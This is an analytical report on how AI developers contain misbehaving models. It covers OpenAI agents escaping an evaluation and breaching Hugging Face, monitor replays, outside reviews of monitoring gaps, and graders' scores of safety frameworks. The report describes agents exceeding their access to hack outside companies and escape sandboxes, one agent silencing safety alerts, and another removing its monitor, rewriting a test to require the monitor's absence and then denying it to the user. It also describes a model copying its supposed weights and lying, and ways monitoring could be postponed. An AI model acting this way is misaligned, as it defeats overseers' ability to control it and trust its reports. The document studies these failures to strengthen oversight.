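A good restart rule would therefore require both a repaired boundary and an explanation of the model's behaviour. The explanation can take much longer. OpenAI needed more than a month to publish its findings, and a developer under pressure to ship a model won't want to wait that long after every odd event. As a compromise, the developer could restart earlier but reduce the models' tools and network access until the explanation is ready.

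The findings also suggest that OpenAI could end a run automatically once an agent has spent a fixed amount of effort without progress, a simple safeguard that nobody was using. This would not require detecting any misbehaviour. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. Agents with an impossible task and a large reasoning budget kept trying increasingly risky ideas. OpenAI is now training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken.

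An incident can also leave behind access that later models can use. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in a separate test, another internal model, from the same family as Astra, found security material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to give itself administrator access.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, criticized OpenAI for missing its agents' message board, telling Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". His criticism is fair, but OpenAI's mistake is easier to understand because the tests ran in a supposedly sealed environment. The company had reserved its monitoring for the work it considered riskiest, and it had judged that risk by where it thought the models were.

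### Would the new monitors have caught it?

In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its current monitors switched on. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, Business Today reported. If Control Room had existed at the time and responders had used their full half-hour, OpenAI would have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

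That is a large margin, and the central finding, that monitors would have noticed these agents, is probably right. The agents made little effort to hide. One wrote in its reasoning that its actions were "arguably unauthorized", which a monitor with access to that reasoning could easily flag.

The replay is much weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform in the next incident. OpenAI ran it on its own, with no published independent validation, and already knew what the agents had done. In August the company described improving its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour involved, "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the monitors in the replay included those improvements, they were tested on behaviour they had already been adjusted to recognise.

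Later models may also write less openly about their plans. OpenAI acknowledges that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. Its monitors work better when they use a stronger model. Those based on Sol caught significantly more than those based on Terra and Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models. However, part of the difference is because OpenAI had tuned the instructions for Sol, and Diario TI notes that the company did not give the detection rates.

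A replay can't test how people respond either. The July break-in began on a Saturday and grew out of an evaluation, and OpenAI now sends pages about evaluations only during working hours. A weekend without pages lasts about twice as long as the 30-hour warning. OpenAI could test the response with unannounced drills, in which a harmless agent sets off a critical alert at an inconvenient time and someone measures how long the run takes to stop.

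METR and Redwood Research provide some independent evidence, though about an older system. From 21 July to 11 August, they looked for weaknesses in the monitoring that OpenAI had used until 21 July. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July might have gone unreviewed. The monitor started its review only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could postpone the review indefinitely by continuing to work. The software that OpenAI was trying to monitor also controlled some settings that switched off monitoring for new agents.

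These flaws have little to do with how capable the monitor is. Even a perfect reviewer can't stop an agent if it receives the transcript after the agent has finished. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the flaws and is still working on one. METR originally reported that OpenAI had fixed them all, then corrected its notice on 29 October.

The exercise was a pilot. OpenAI could redact confidential information, and the reviewers did not assess the later changes. They still found practical problems that replaying one known incident would never reveal, so a second round on the current system would be more useful than another replay.

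### A faster response in September

The next escape, on 20 September, tested the new monitors. A research model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. (IANS dates this to 2 September, but 20 September fits better with the length of the pause that followed.) OpenAI's monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

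OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家 reported. It resumed on 1 October without live internet access during frontier training.

The improvement from 54 days to 15 minutes is large, but the two events aren't quite comparable. The September escape involved a single model with limited access, and it happened in frontier training, the only kind of work for which staff are paged around the clock. It may have been the easiest case for the new system. Still, it happened without warning, and OpenAI's staff responded well within their own time limits.

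After July, OpenAI spent two months tightening its isolation, but a configuration mistake still let a model out. This is a good reason to plan the response to an escape as carefully as the containment.

### Agents that switched off the alarm

In October, two agents interfered with their own monitoring. Both were doing ordinary engineering work inside OpenAI and used models already available to the public, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*.

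On 3 October, an agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol silenced security alerts after a researcher told it not to post in Slack. The agent had first decided, correctly, that the instruction did not apply to safety alerts, but it later reversed that decision, even though a subagent (a helper it had assigned part of the task) had warned against silencing them. The monitor continued to record its findings, but nobody received them.

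Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reported that on 6 October, a GPT-6 Astra agent left out the monitor while moving a program to new code. The agent also replaced a test that checked for monitoring with one that required monitoring to be absent. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said it had not.

OpenAI gave neither event its top severity rating, P0, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically. That is partly understandable, because nobody outside the company suffered harm, and a team that received an urgent page for every bad code change would soon start to ignore its pages.

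But the whole response depends on alerts reaching people. If the alerts are silenced, the 61-minute limit no longer holds, because the step allotted the first 30 minutes never finishes. Disabling a monitor should therefore count as a serious trigger even when the agent seems to have done it by mistake, at least until someone has switched the monitor back on and checked what happened while it was off.

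OpenAI chose to block such changes before they take effect. All internal Codex use already goes through Auto-Review, a system that can refuse an agent's actions, and OpenAI has now specifically instructed it to stop attempts to disable monitoring. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of work and to automatically shut down any job that falls short. This would help when monitored agents launch new deployments with monitoring turned off, which has happened in several cases.

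These measures deal with what the agents did, but OpenAI still doesn't know why they did it. The agents may have failed to understand the purpose of the monitors, or they may have a tendency to evade them. OpenAI plans to investigate by running paired tests, rerunning the agents many times from the same point, and examining the models' internal activity. The answer will affect how much the company can rely on instructions like the new ones.

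In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi had already criticised this pattern of response when discussing the model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from its employees earlier in the summer. He praised the company for taking the model offline and for its candid report, but argued that a developer who keeps patching individual problems without fixing the underlying misalignment is "sitting on a time bomb", because the models will get better at escaping while the patches cover only past attempts.

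His argument is strong, but the underlying problem is hard to fix by training alone, because penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it may only teach it to hide its reasoning. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off the monitors, and keeps the example in the training data. The monitors can stop a run, but OpenAI has to train good behaviour separately, for example by teaching models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

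### Incidents at other developers

Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It revealed in July that Claude had escaped testing and breached three companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Anadolu Agency reported that the breaches took place during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, three to four months before the disclosure on 30 July.

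Anthropic later reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions against other outside organisations, including some US government websites. The White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS. OpenAI's agents had also probed or hacked government websites in several countries, and its models had unexpectedly reached the internet in two third-party evaluations. Engadget includes Google among the companies whose models have reportedly misbehaved.

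Several of these cases began in tests where developers had weakened the safeguards or misconfigured the environment. After the July incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model would compromise the infrastructure around it. The model's tendency to do so could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the instructions and software that accompany it in ChatGPT. Some tests require removing these protections, but developers can use them in all other tests and keep an incident team on call when they are removed.

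When a third party runs an evaluation, the developer may not control the computers. The tester would then need its own way to stop the model, and an agreement with the developer on who calls whom if the model escapes. Otherwise each side may assume the other is watching the model.

### The pauses

OpenAI stopped or delayed work repeatedly between July and November 2026, often without a published rule that obliged it to.

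| What OpenAI paused or held back | How long | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, after the July incident | Resumed job by job; some work was still on hold on 18 August | No. The alert rules came later. |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, from 7 August | Until each job met the new standard | Partly. The Preparedness Framework required controls during development for a model forecast to reach Critical. |
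| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | No |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* | No |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, after the September escape | 11 days, to 1 October | Only for the run in which the model escaped |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Still on hold on 18 November | Partly. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release. |

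The Preparedness Framework had so little influence because its strictest duties depend on capability. Its rule on halting development, set out in April 2025, applies to models that reach Critical. The model behind the July break-in was comparable in scale to Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. A model could therefore break into another company without triggering the duty to halt development that would apply to a better-behaved model with a higher test score.

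OpenAI's August alert rule fills part of this gap because it responds to behaviour. But it requires a pause only in "the activity" that set off the alert. When OpenAI stopped all its most capable models in September, it used its own judgement and went well beyond the rule.

OpenAI's reasons went beyond security. Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company was slowing down because its unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". thezvi concludes that misalignment was perhaps the main reason for the August pause, ahead of the July incident and Astra's capabilities. If so, OpenAI's framework hardly addresses the main reason for the pause.

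In a similar case, OpenAI cancelled the planned September launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model reportedly showed more deception in internal tests than earlier models had. OpenAI later said only that it holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Under its framework, if a High or Critical model tends to deceive its overseers, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. It may have been unable to show this for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it hasn't published the level of deception at which it would cancel a launch.

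OpenAI deserves some credit for the pauses, which delayed valuable work. Several went further than anything it had promised in public. They also show that a developer can stop its largest projects for days or weeks and recover, which makes it harder to argue that pauses are impractical.

However, when a pause is left to judgement, it depends on who is judging and how close the competition is. OpenAI's leaders were under intense public scrutiny after July. A similar escape might get a different response if the public were paying less attention and a tired team discovered it a week before a major launch. A written rule would be most useful then. It could require, for example, that if any model reaches the internet without permission, the company stops all models at least as capable from using tools until it has found the cause and tested the repair. OpenAI did roughly this in September, so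 it should be able to commit to doing it again.

OpenAI does have reason to avoid a rule that is too broad. If every minor escape stopped all frontier work for 11 days, staff might hesitate to report them. The rule would need to distinguish a model that loads a forbidden web page from one that attacks another company, and let a pause end early if the cause turns out to be trivial.

### If the developer can't find the model

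Every response so far has relied on the model running on the developer's own computers. Fortune (2026) pointed out that in July OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. It would be much worse if a model copied itself to other machines and its developer could no longer locate it.

There is limited evidence that models might try to copy their own weights to another server. In tests where Apollo Research strongly instructed models to pursue a goal, Claude 3 Opus copied what it believed were its own weights and then lied about it. The weights weren't real, and the forceful instruction makes the result less informative about normal use. In a real attempt, the model would also have to get very large files past the developer's network controls and find enough computing power to run them, but newer models are far better at hacking than Claude 3 Opus was.

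Control Room would not work against such a copy, because the copy's requests would not go through OpenAI's inference engines. Pausing training or revoking internal passwords would not stop it either. A law requiring developers to be able to shut their models down, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would also not work against any copy that a developer could not reach.

If a copy of a model went missing, the developer would have to tell others before investigating. In July, OpenAI investigated first and told others afterwards, which was tolerable because it could shut the agents down itself. The people able to shut down a missing copy might work for a cloud provider that had unknowingly rented it a server. The developer would need to call them within minutes, with enough technical detail for them to recognise the model and enough credibility for them to disconnect a paying customer.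 This would be difficult to arrange during the emergency, so a containment plan should list cloud providers' emergency phone numbers in advance.

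## How do outside graders score the plans?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Anthropic the highest score of twelve AI developers. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) also ranked Anthropic first, out of nine. But Guidelight, which scores containment plans separately, gave Anthropic's plan 0 out of 5, the same as Meta's and lower than OpenAI's, Google's or xAI's.

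These results can all be right, because the graders looked at different things.

### What each assessment measures

Guidelight's assessment is the narrowest. In August 2026 it scored Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI from 0 to 5 on six priority practices from Control, a standard it wrote itself. One practice is having a containment plan. Assodigitale, citing the technology site TechCrunch, lists several others: recording and monitoring what models do inside the company, suspending a model after a rise in flagged behaviour, having independent parties check the controls, and publishing the results. Guidelight used only publicly available material.

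Stelling and her co-authors did their study at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored the text of the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries with decades of practice in managing severe risks, such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and suggestions for improvement.

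Some of these criteria turn an if-then commitment into a pair of measurements. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous a model has become, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. For example, a developer might promise that its monitors will catch 99% of staged escape attempts once an agent can break into six of ten practice networks. If they catch only 95%, the developer has to pause. The developer should also explain why 99% would keep the remaining risk below a limit it has stated in advance.

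The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Only four indicators assess safety frameworks. Others include how models score on safety benchmarks, whether staff can safely report wrongdoing, and how the company supplies armed forces. The institute collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered.

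Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. It keeps the individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C means that the experts agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

| | Guidelight | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
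|---|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies | 5 | 12 | 9 |
| What they scored | Six control practices | 65 criteria for safety frameworks | 37 indicators of safety practice in general |
| Evidence | Public material | The published frameworks | Public material and a company survey |
| Scorers | Guidelight | SaferAI researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Scale | 0 to 5 | Percentage | US letter grades, F to A+ |

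### The containment scores

Guidelight scored OpenAI highest on containment plans, with 3, followed by Google with 2 and xAI with 1. OpenAI earned its score mainly for its past actions. According to Assodigitale, Guidelight credited it with repeatedly suspending work, including internal development and training, after security incidents, and with describing the steps it had to complete before restarting. But Guidelight could not identify a formal public plan for future incidents.

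Adler linked OpenAI's better score to the Hugging Face break-in, after which the company published more about how it isolates misbehaving models. OpenAI would probably have scored lower if its models had never escaped, because it would have had no response to describe. This is a weakness of grading a company partly on how it handled past emergencies. A developer with no incidents can still publish its plan or the results of a drill to show that it is prepared.

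Guidelight based Anthropic's 0 on the company's August Risk Report. It didn't find blocking the model's deployment among the possible outcomes of an investigation into misalignment or a control incident. Anthropic could still block a model, and the omission may be an oversight. But a containment plan should tell staff in advance that they can do this, so Guidelight had a fair reason to mark the company down.

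At Meta, Guidelight found no evidence of a response plan or of any intention to adopt one. This gap seems to go back to at least July 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet *Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) recorded that the institute had found no public control plan at Meta or OpenAI. A control plan is broader than a containment plan because it also includes technical measures for detecting and preventing misaligned behaviour during internal use. Over the next thirteen months, OpenAI went from having no public plan of this kind to the best containment score of the five, and most of that change probably came after July 2026.

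Outsiders can check whether a company has published a containment plan, although judging whether the plan would work is much harder. SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* contrasts containment planning with forecasts of human extinction, which nobody can disprove in the near term.

### The framework scores

In the SaferAI study, overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it matched the best existing score on every criterion.

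| Part of the framework | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 17% | 11 |

Nearly tripling the median score would not require any new kind of commitment, because every commitment that counts towards the peer ceiling already exists at some company. This partly answers the objection that the study holds a young industry to the standards of nuclear power, though it doesn't show that one company could keep all of those commitments at once. The authors accept that low scores may be natural at this stage.

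The gap is largest in governance, where improvement should also be easiest, because a company can appoint an executive or an auditor without any scientific progress. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk is 0%, and only Anthropic documents a similar position. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis, the peer ceiling is only 28%, which suggests that nobody knows how to do it well yet.

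Two of the study's findings are directly relevant to autonomous models. Most companies score near zero on looking for risks they haven't already named, and the measures they describe against loss of control are mostly open research directions.

For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D−, partly because they have dedicated safety teams, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

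The institute's experts made several of the same criticisms as SaferAI. They found that thresholds rarely involve numbers and that few companies give anyone independent the power to stop a release. They objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. They described xAI's thresholds as effectively non-binding because no procedure links crossing a threshold to a deployment decision.

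This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI and also drew on SaferAI's evidence. Its own experts decided the grades, but they judged much the same material by the same categories. If SaferAI had overlooked an important commitment, the experts might well have missed it too.

The graders' agreement about loss of control is more convincing because Guidelight used a different standard and reached a similar result. Companies scored lowest in existential safety, one of the Future of Life Institute's six domains, which covers preparing for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. These grades are slightly better than those in the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which no company scored above a D in this domain.

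One of the experts complained about companies' reliance on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, saying that "detection is not prevention". The criticism also applies to monitors that only write a log. It is weaker when an alert can stop the model, as it can with OpenAI's Control Room, which did not exist when the experts wrote.

### How much the weights matter

Guidelight's results are sensitive to how much the containment item counts. Across all six practices, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly tie with an average of 2.50. If every practice counts equally, each company has 6 × 2.50 = 15 points. Anthropic earned none of its points on containment plans, and OpenAI earned three. The averages under different weights would be:

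| Weight of the containment item | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 15 ÷ 5 = 3.0 | 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 |
| Same as the others | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 | 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5 |
| Double | 15 ÷ 7 = 2.1 | 18 ÷ 7 = 2.6 |

Anthropic and OpenAI tie because Anthropic does better on the everyday practices taken together and OpenAI does better on emergencies. The more weight someone gives containment plans relative to the other practices, the better OpenAI's record looks compared with Anthropic's.

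Weights can matter even more in a longer list of criteria. The Future of Life Institute's scoring sheet *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (July 2025) bases 35% of one category's score on whether the company has set a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk it will accept. xAI scored far higher on this than any other company. It got 90% for describing its tolerance in words, 75% for using some numbers and 50% for expressing it fully as a probability multiplied by a severity. These average roughly 71% and make up 80% of the tolerance score. The other 20% is for explaining how the company chose its tolerance, and every company scored 0% on that. xAI's result was therefore about 0.8 × 71% = 57%.

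The last column below shows what each company's category score would be without risk tolerance. The calculation removes risk tolerance, which has a 35% weight in the category, and rescales the rest.

| Company | Whole category | Risk tolerance | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 36% | 24% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 34% | 16% | 44% |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 3% | 46% |
| xAI | 31% | 57% | 17% |
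| Anthropic | 26% | 7% | 36% |

Google DeepMind and xAI tie at 31% on the whole category. Without risk tolerance, Google DeepMind would come first and xAI last by a wide margin. It makes sense to give risk tolerance a lot of weight, because the other thresholds should follow from it, but the overall scores don't show this difference between the two companies.

These scores have also changed since then. In the SaferAI study, every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. Either xAI's framework became less specific or the scorers became stricter, and the totals don't show which.

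In the institute's 2026 index, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI hardly depends on how the six domains are weighted, since Anthropic leads in five of them. The lower ranks depend more on the weights. xAI came seventh with 0.65, behind Z.ai with 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud with 0.87. Much of that gap comes from xAI's F for current harms, where the experts criticised it over sexual images of real people, including minors. Without that domain, the three companies would score roughly the same.

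Small differences in score can also change a letter grade. The institute's table gives OpenAI a C for its score of 2.28, down from a C+ in the winter, although its text lists the same score as a C+. A C+ is worth 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 if the institute rounds down. The lower grade doesn't indicate a significant decline.

### Why Anthropic leads overall but gets 0 for containment

Part of the explanation is that Stelling and colleagues use "containment" to mean information security measures that stop a thief from stealing a model or the model from copying itself out. A company could do well on those criteria by protecting its model weights carefully, without having decided what staff should do after an agent misbehaves.

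Anthropic also does well on things that are valuable but have little to do with emergencies. The Future of Life Institute praised its detailed definitions, threat modelling, transparency, Responsible Scaling Officer and outside checks on procedure. These help with decisions that the company has weeks to make, but not with urgent ones, such as whether an engineer should revoke an agent's passwords.

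A containment plan has little influence on the institute's overall grade. The institute's most relevant indicator, out of 37, covers internal monitoring and control. It is one of four indicators in the existential safety domain, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. The experts choose their own weights, but if they weighted the four equally, this indicator would make up about 4% of the overall score (1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24). In Guidelight's assessment, the containment item makes up about 17% (1/6).

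The highest grade is worth 4.3 points, so going from zero to full marks on this indicator would raise a company's overall score by 4.3 ÷ 24 = 0.18. If Anthropic dropped from full marks to zero and OpenAI did the reverse, the gap between them would shrink by 0.36. Anthropic currently leads by 0.38, so it would still come first.

| Company | Future of Life Institute: overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Guidelight: containment plan |
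|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | D+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | 3 |
| Google (DeepMind) | C (2.01) | C | D | 2 |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | F | 0 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 1 |

The two rankings don't predict each other well. xAI fails the institute's index but scores above Anthropic and Meta on containment plans. That lead is one point on one of six items, which is not much evidence that xAI would respond better to an escape. The institute also found no sign that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

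The SaferAI score also dates from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. The institute's experts saw the new version, and one said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They still graded it above every other framework. It was the most detailed, and several competitors had weakened their own commitments to pause.

### How the companies replied

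Four of the five companies Guidelight graded replied to TechCrunch's questions, and Assodigitale reports what they said. xAI did not comment by the deadline.

OpenAI said it has used an existing process to restrict a model's permissions, suspend its work, limit its distribution or take it fully offline. Its record in July and September supports the claim. That makes it harder to see why the company hasn't published the process. OpenAI could publish who may order each step and what would require them to, without including technical details that would help an attacker.

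Google said the report did not reflect the full extent of its safety and security measures, but didn't answer when asked whether it had an undisclosed internal plan. Meta also didn't say whether it had a plan, and referred to its existing framework, which covers risk thresholds and testing for loss of containment. The framework reasonably describes how Meta would decide whether a model is dangerous, but it doesn't address what staff would do if one escaped containment.

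Anthropic gave the most informative reply. It said that if it found a model trying to evade oversight or subvert human control, the company would do a risk assessment to decide whether containment was the right response.

Anthropic's approach of assessing the risk before restricting the model has some merit, since many alerts turn out to be trivial. But that order is risky, and it leaves the main decision until the emergency. Under OpenAI's August rule, staff should pause the activity unless they can quickly show that the alert is false. Anthropic could likewise restrict the model first, then use its risk assessment to decide when to lift the restrictions.

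Companies may also have legal reasons to say little. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer and founder of Metaverse Law, told TechCrunch that if a company made very specific statements and didn't keep to them, others could accuse it of unfair or deceptive commercial communication. This risk probably does deter companies, but it is an odd defence of having no public plan at all, because a company only runs the risk if it expects to break its commitments.

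### Published plans and actual practice

All three graders warn that their scores depend heavily on what companies disclose. Guidelight doesn't claim that a company without a public plan has no internal one. The Future of Life Institute says it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and it has to assume companies' official reports are true. Stelling and colleagues add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was.

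A score can be too low if a company keeps a good plan secret, as Google may do. It can also be too high, which is more dangerous because it reassures people. This happens if a company publishes a good plan but doesn't follow it, or if the plan fails under pressure.

For example, a grader reading OpenAI's framework in May 2026 could not have known that the company was failing to act on warnings about its agents.

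The institute can sometimes detect such a gap by looking at a company's record. For example, it considered Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Checking a containment plan this way would mean comparing it with the time the company took to stop a model in a real incident, but few companies have published enough about an incident to make that possible.

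A survey can also correct some scores that would otherwise be too low because a company publishes little. Z.ai has no published safety framework, but the institute credited it with some meaningful incident-response systems and protections for internal deployment. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the survey, so DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud may have similar systems that nobody outside knows about.

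Grading companies on what they disclose can also penalise them for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how outside testing relates to internal deployment, and it admitted that one round of testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The institute then advised OpenAI to evaluate these risks before internal use. It gave no such advice to the companies that had said nothing, although they may well do the same or worse. A fairer method would give companies some credit for answering and give the lowest score to those that don't.

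Some of the institute's indicators also have little to do with whether a company could stop a dangerous model. One is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. For readers interested mainly in containment, the grades for individual domains are more useful than the overall grade.

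### Have the graders updated their scores?

None of the three appears to have regraded a company since the disclosures of autumn 2026. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so its grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in either. SaferAI updated its ratings in July, according to the institute. Guidelight published its grades in August, before OpenAI's September escape, OpenAI's rule against live internet access in frontier training, and Control Room. The institute may be the first of the three to take these developments into account, because it publishes its index twice a year and its last winter edition came out in December 2025.

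OpenAI would probably score higher on some of Guidelight's practices now because of its wider monitoring, Control Room and the outside review of its earlier monitoring. Its safety review before internal use also partly meets the institute's recommendation. The case for a higher score on the containment plan itself is weaker because OpenAI still hasn't published a plan.

Anthropic has reportedly decided to restrict its newest models' internet access. This should make an escape less likely, but to improve its score of 0, Anthropic would need to say what happens to a model after it escapes.

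New disclosures could also lower scores. Adler warned in August that shutting a model down after an incident may not be enough if the model has already disabled the company's controls. In October, two of OpenAI's agents interfered with their own monitoring. A grader would have to decide whether to mark OpenAI down for the incident or give it credit for reporting it, and that decision will affect how much other companies disclose.

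## Are the commitments specific enough to be verified?

An outsider can tell whether a developer kept a promise only if the wording settles what would count as breaking it. To be fully checkable, a commitment needs six things:

1. An observable trigger: the event, date or test result that starts the duty.
2. A stated value that separates enough from not enough, such as "catches 99% of staged escape attempts".
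3. A named action, such as stopping a training run.
4. A deadline for the action.
5. A named judge, meaning the person or body that decides whether the company met the terms.
6. Published evidence that would let someone else reach the same verdict.

A commitment can sound precise and still be impossible for outsiders to verify. Suppose a company promises to stop a training run within 30 minutes if the model reaches the internet. If only its own staff can see the logs, the public can't check whether the company stopped the run in time or let it continue for three hours.

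### Testing five clauses

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that it rates High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In August 2026, it added a rule that staff should pause an activity if they can't dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic used to promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but since February 2026 it has promised to delay only under certain competitive conditions. It also set a goal of finishing Phase 1 of its "moonshot" security research by 15 May 2026.

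| Test | OpenAI: "sufficiently minimize" | OpenAI: 30-minute pause | Anthropic: pause, before February 2026 | Anthropic: delay, since February 2026 | Anthropic: "moonshot" goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly: OpenAI's own rating of the model | Partly: a "likely" breach, visible only inside OpenAI | Partly: a model crosses a threshold, or Anthropic can't show that it hasn't | No: depends on rivals' unpublished progress | Yes: a calendar date |
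| Value | No public one | Partly: "conclusively" false has no definition | Partly: a written ASL-3 standard, but no ASL-4 | No: "a strong argument" | Partly: "Phase 1" complete |
| Action | Yes: hold back deployment | Yes: pause the activity | Yes: stop training or deployment | Partly: delay "as needed" | Yes: finish the research phase |
| Deadline | Yes: before deployment | Yes: 30 minutes | Yes: before going further | No: lasts while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | Yes: 15 May, later 30 September |
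| Judge | Yes: OpenAI's leadership, on its advisory group's advice | Partly: three teams, no named decider | Partly: Anthropic itself | Yes: chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Partly: Anthropic itself |
| Evidence | Partly: may be redacted or summarised | Partly: only for incidents OpenAI discloses | Partly: test reports with sensitive parts removed | Partly: redacted Risk Reports | Partly: a public log, with Anthropic's word for the result |

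In every column, the judge works for the company that made the promise.

OpenAI privately sets the value missing from its first clause. For each safeguard, it chooses a method of measurement and an "efficacy threshold". Suppose staff decide that a monitor must catch 99% of staged attacks, and it catches 96%. Staff would know that it had failed, but if leadership then lowered the threshold to 95%, readers outside the company would be told only that the safeguards were sufficient.

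The 30-minute rule is the most precise of the five, but applying it still requires judgement. Somebody has to decide that a breach is likely and critical before the 30 minutes begin, and what counts as conclusive proof of a false alarm. In October, OpenAI gave less than its top severity rating to two incidents in which agents interfered with their own monitoring, so the rule apparently didn't apply.

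A version that passed all six tests might read: "If a training run connects to any address outside the approved list, the on-call security lead stops it within 30 minutes. An outside auditor receives the log within seven days, checks whether we met the limit, and publishes the number of such events and missed deadlines every quarter." This clause may be too strict, since it would stop a run over a harmless software update. But people could debate its strictness in advance and later check whether the company had complied.

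### The pause that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the industry's best-known pause commitment. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy's system of AI Safety Levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outstrips the company's ability to follow its safety procedures.

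Anthropic also promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause. This promise was valuable because a company that has promised investors revenue from its next model can't easily delay that model. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, compared five companies' frameworks and found this commitment only in Anthropic's. Anthropic had removed it by the March 2025 version of its framework.

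The commitment also had exceptions, which GovAI traces through the versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to make a serious case to the US government for regulation.

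According to its summary, the May 2025 version also allowed a softer first response. If a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic couldn't put in place immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old policy as a binary trigger, which makes it sound stricter than it was.

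When Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, its main reason was that a careful company would fall behind careless ones. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

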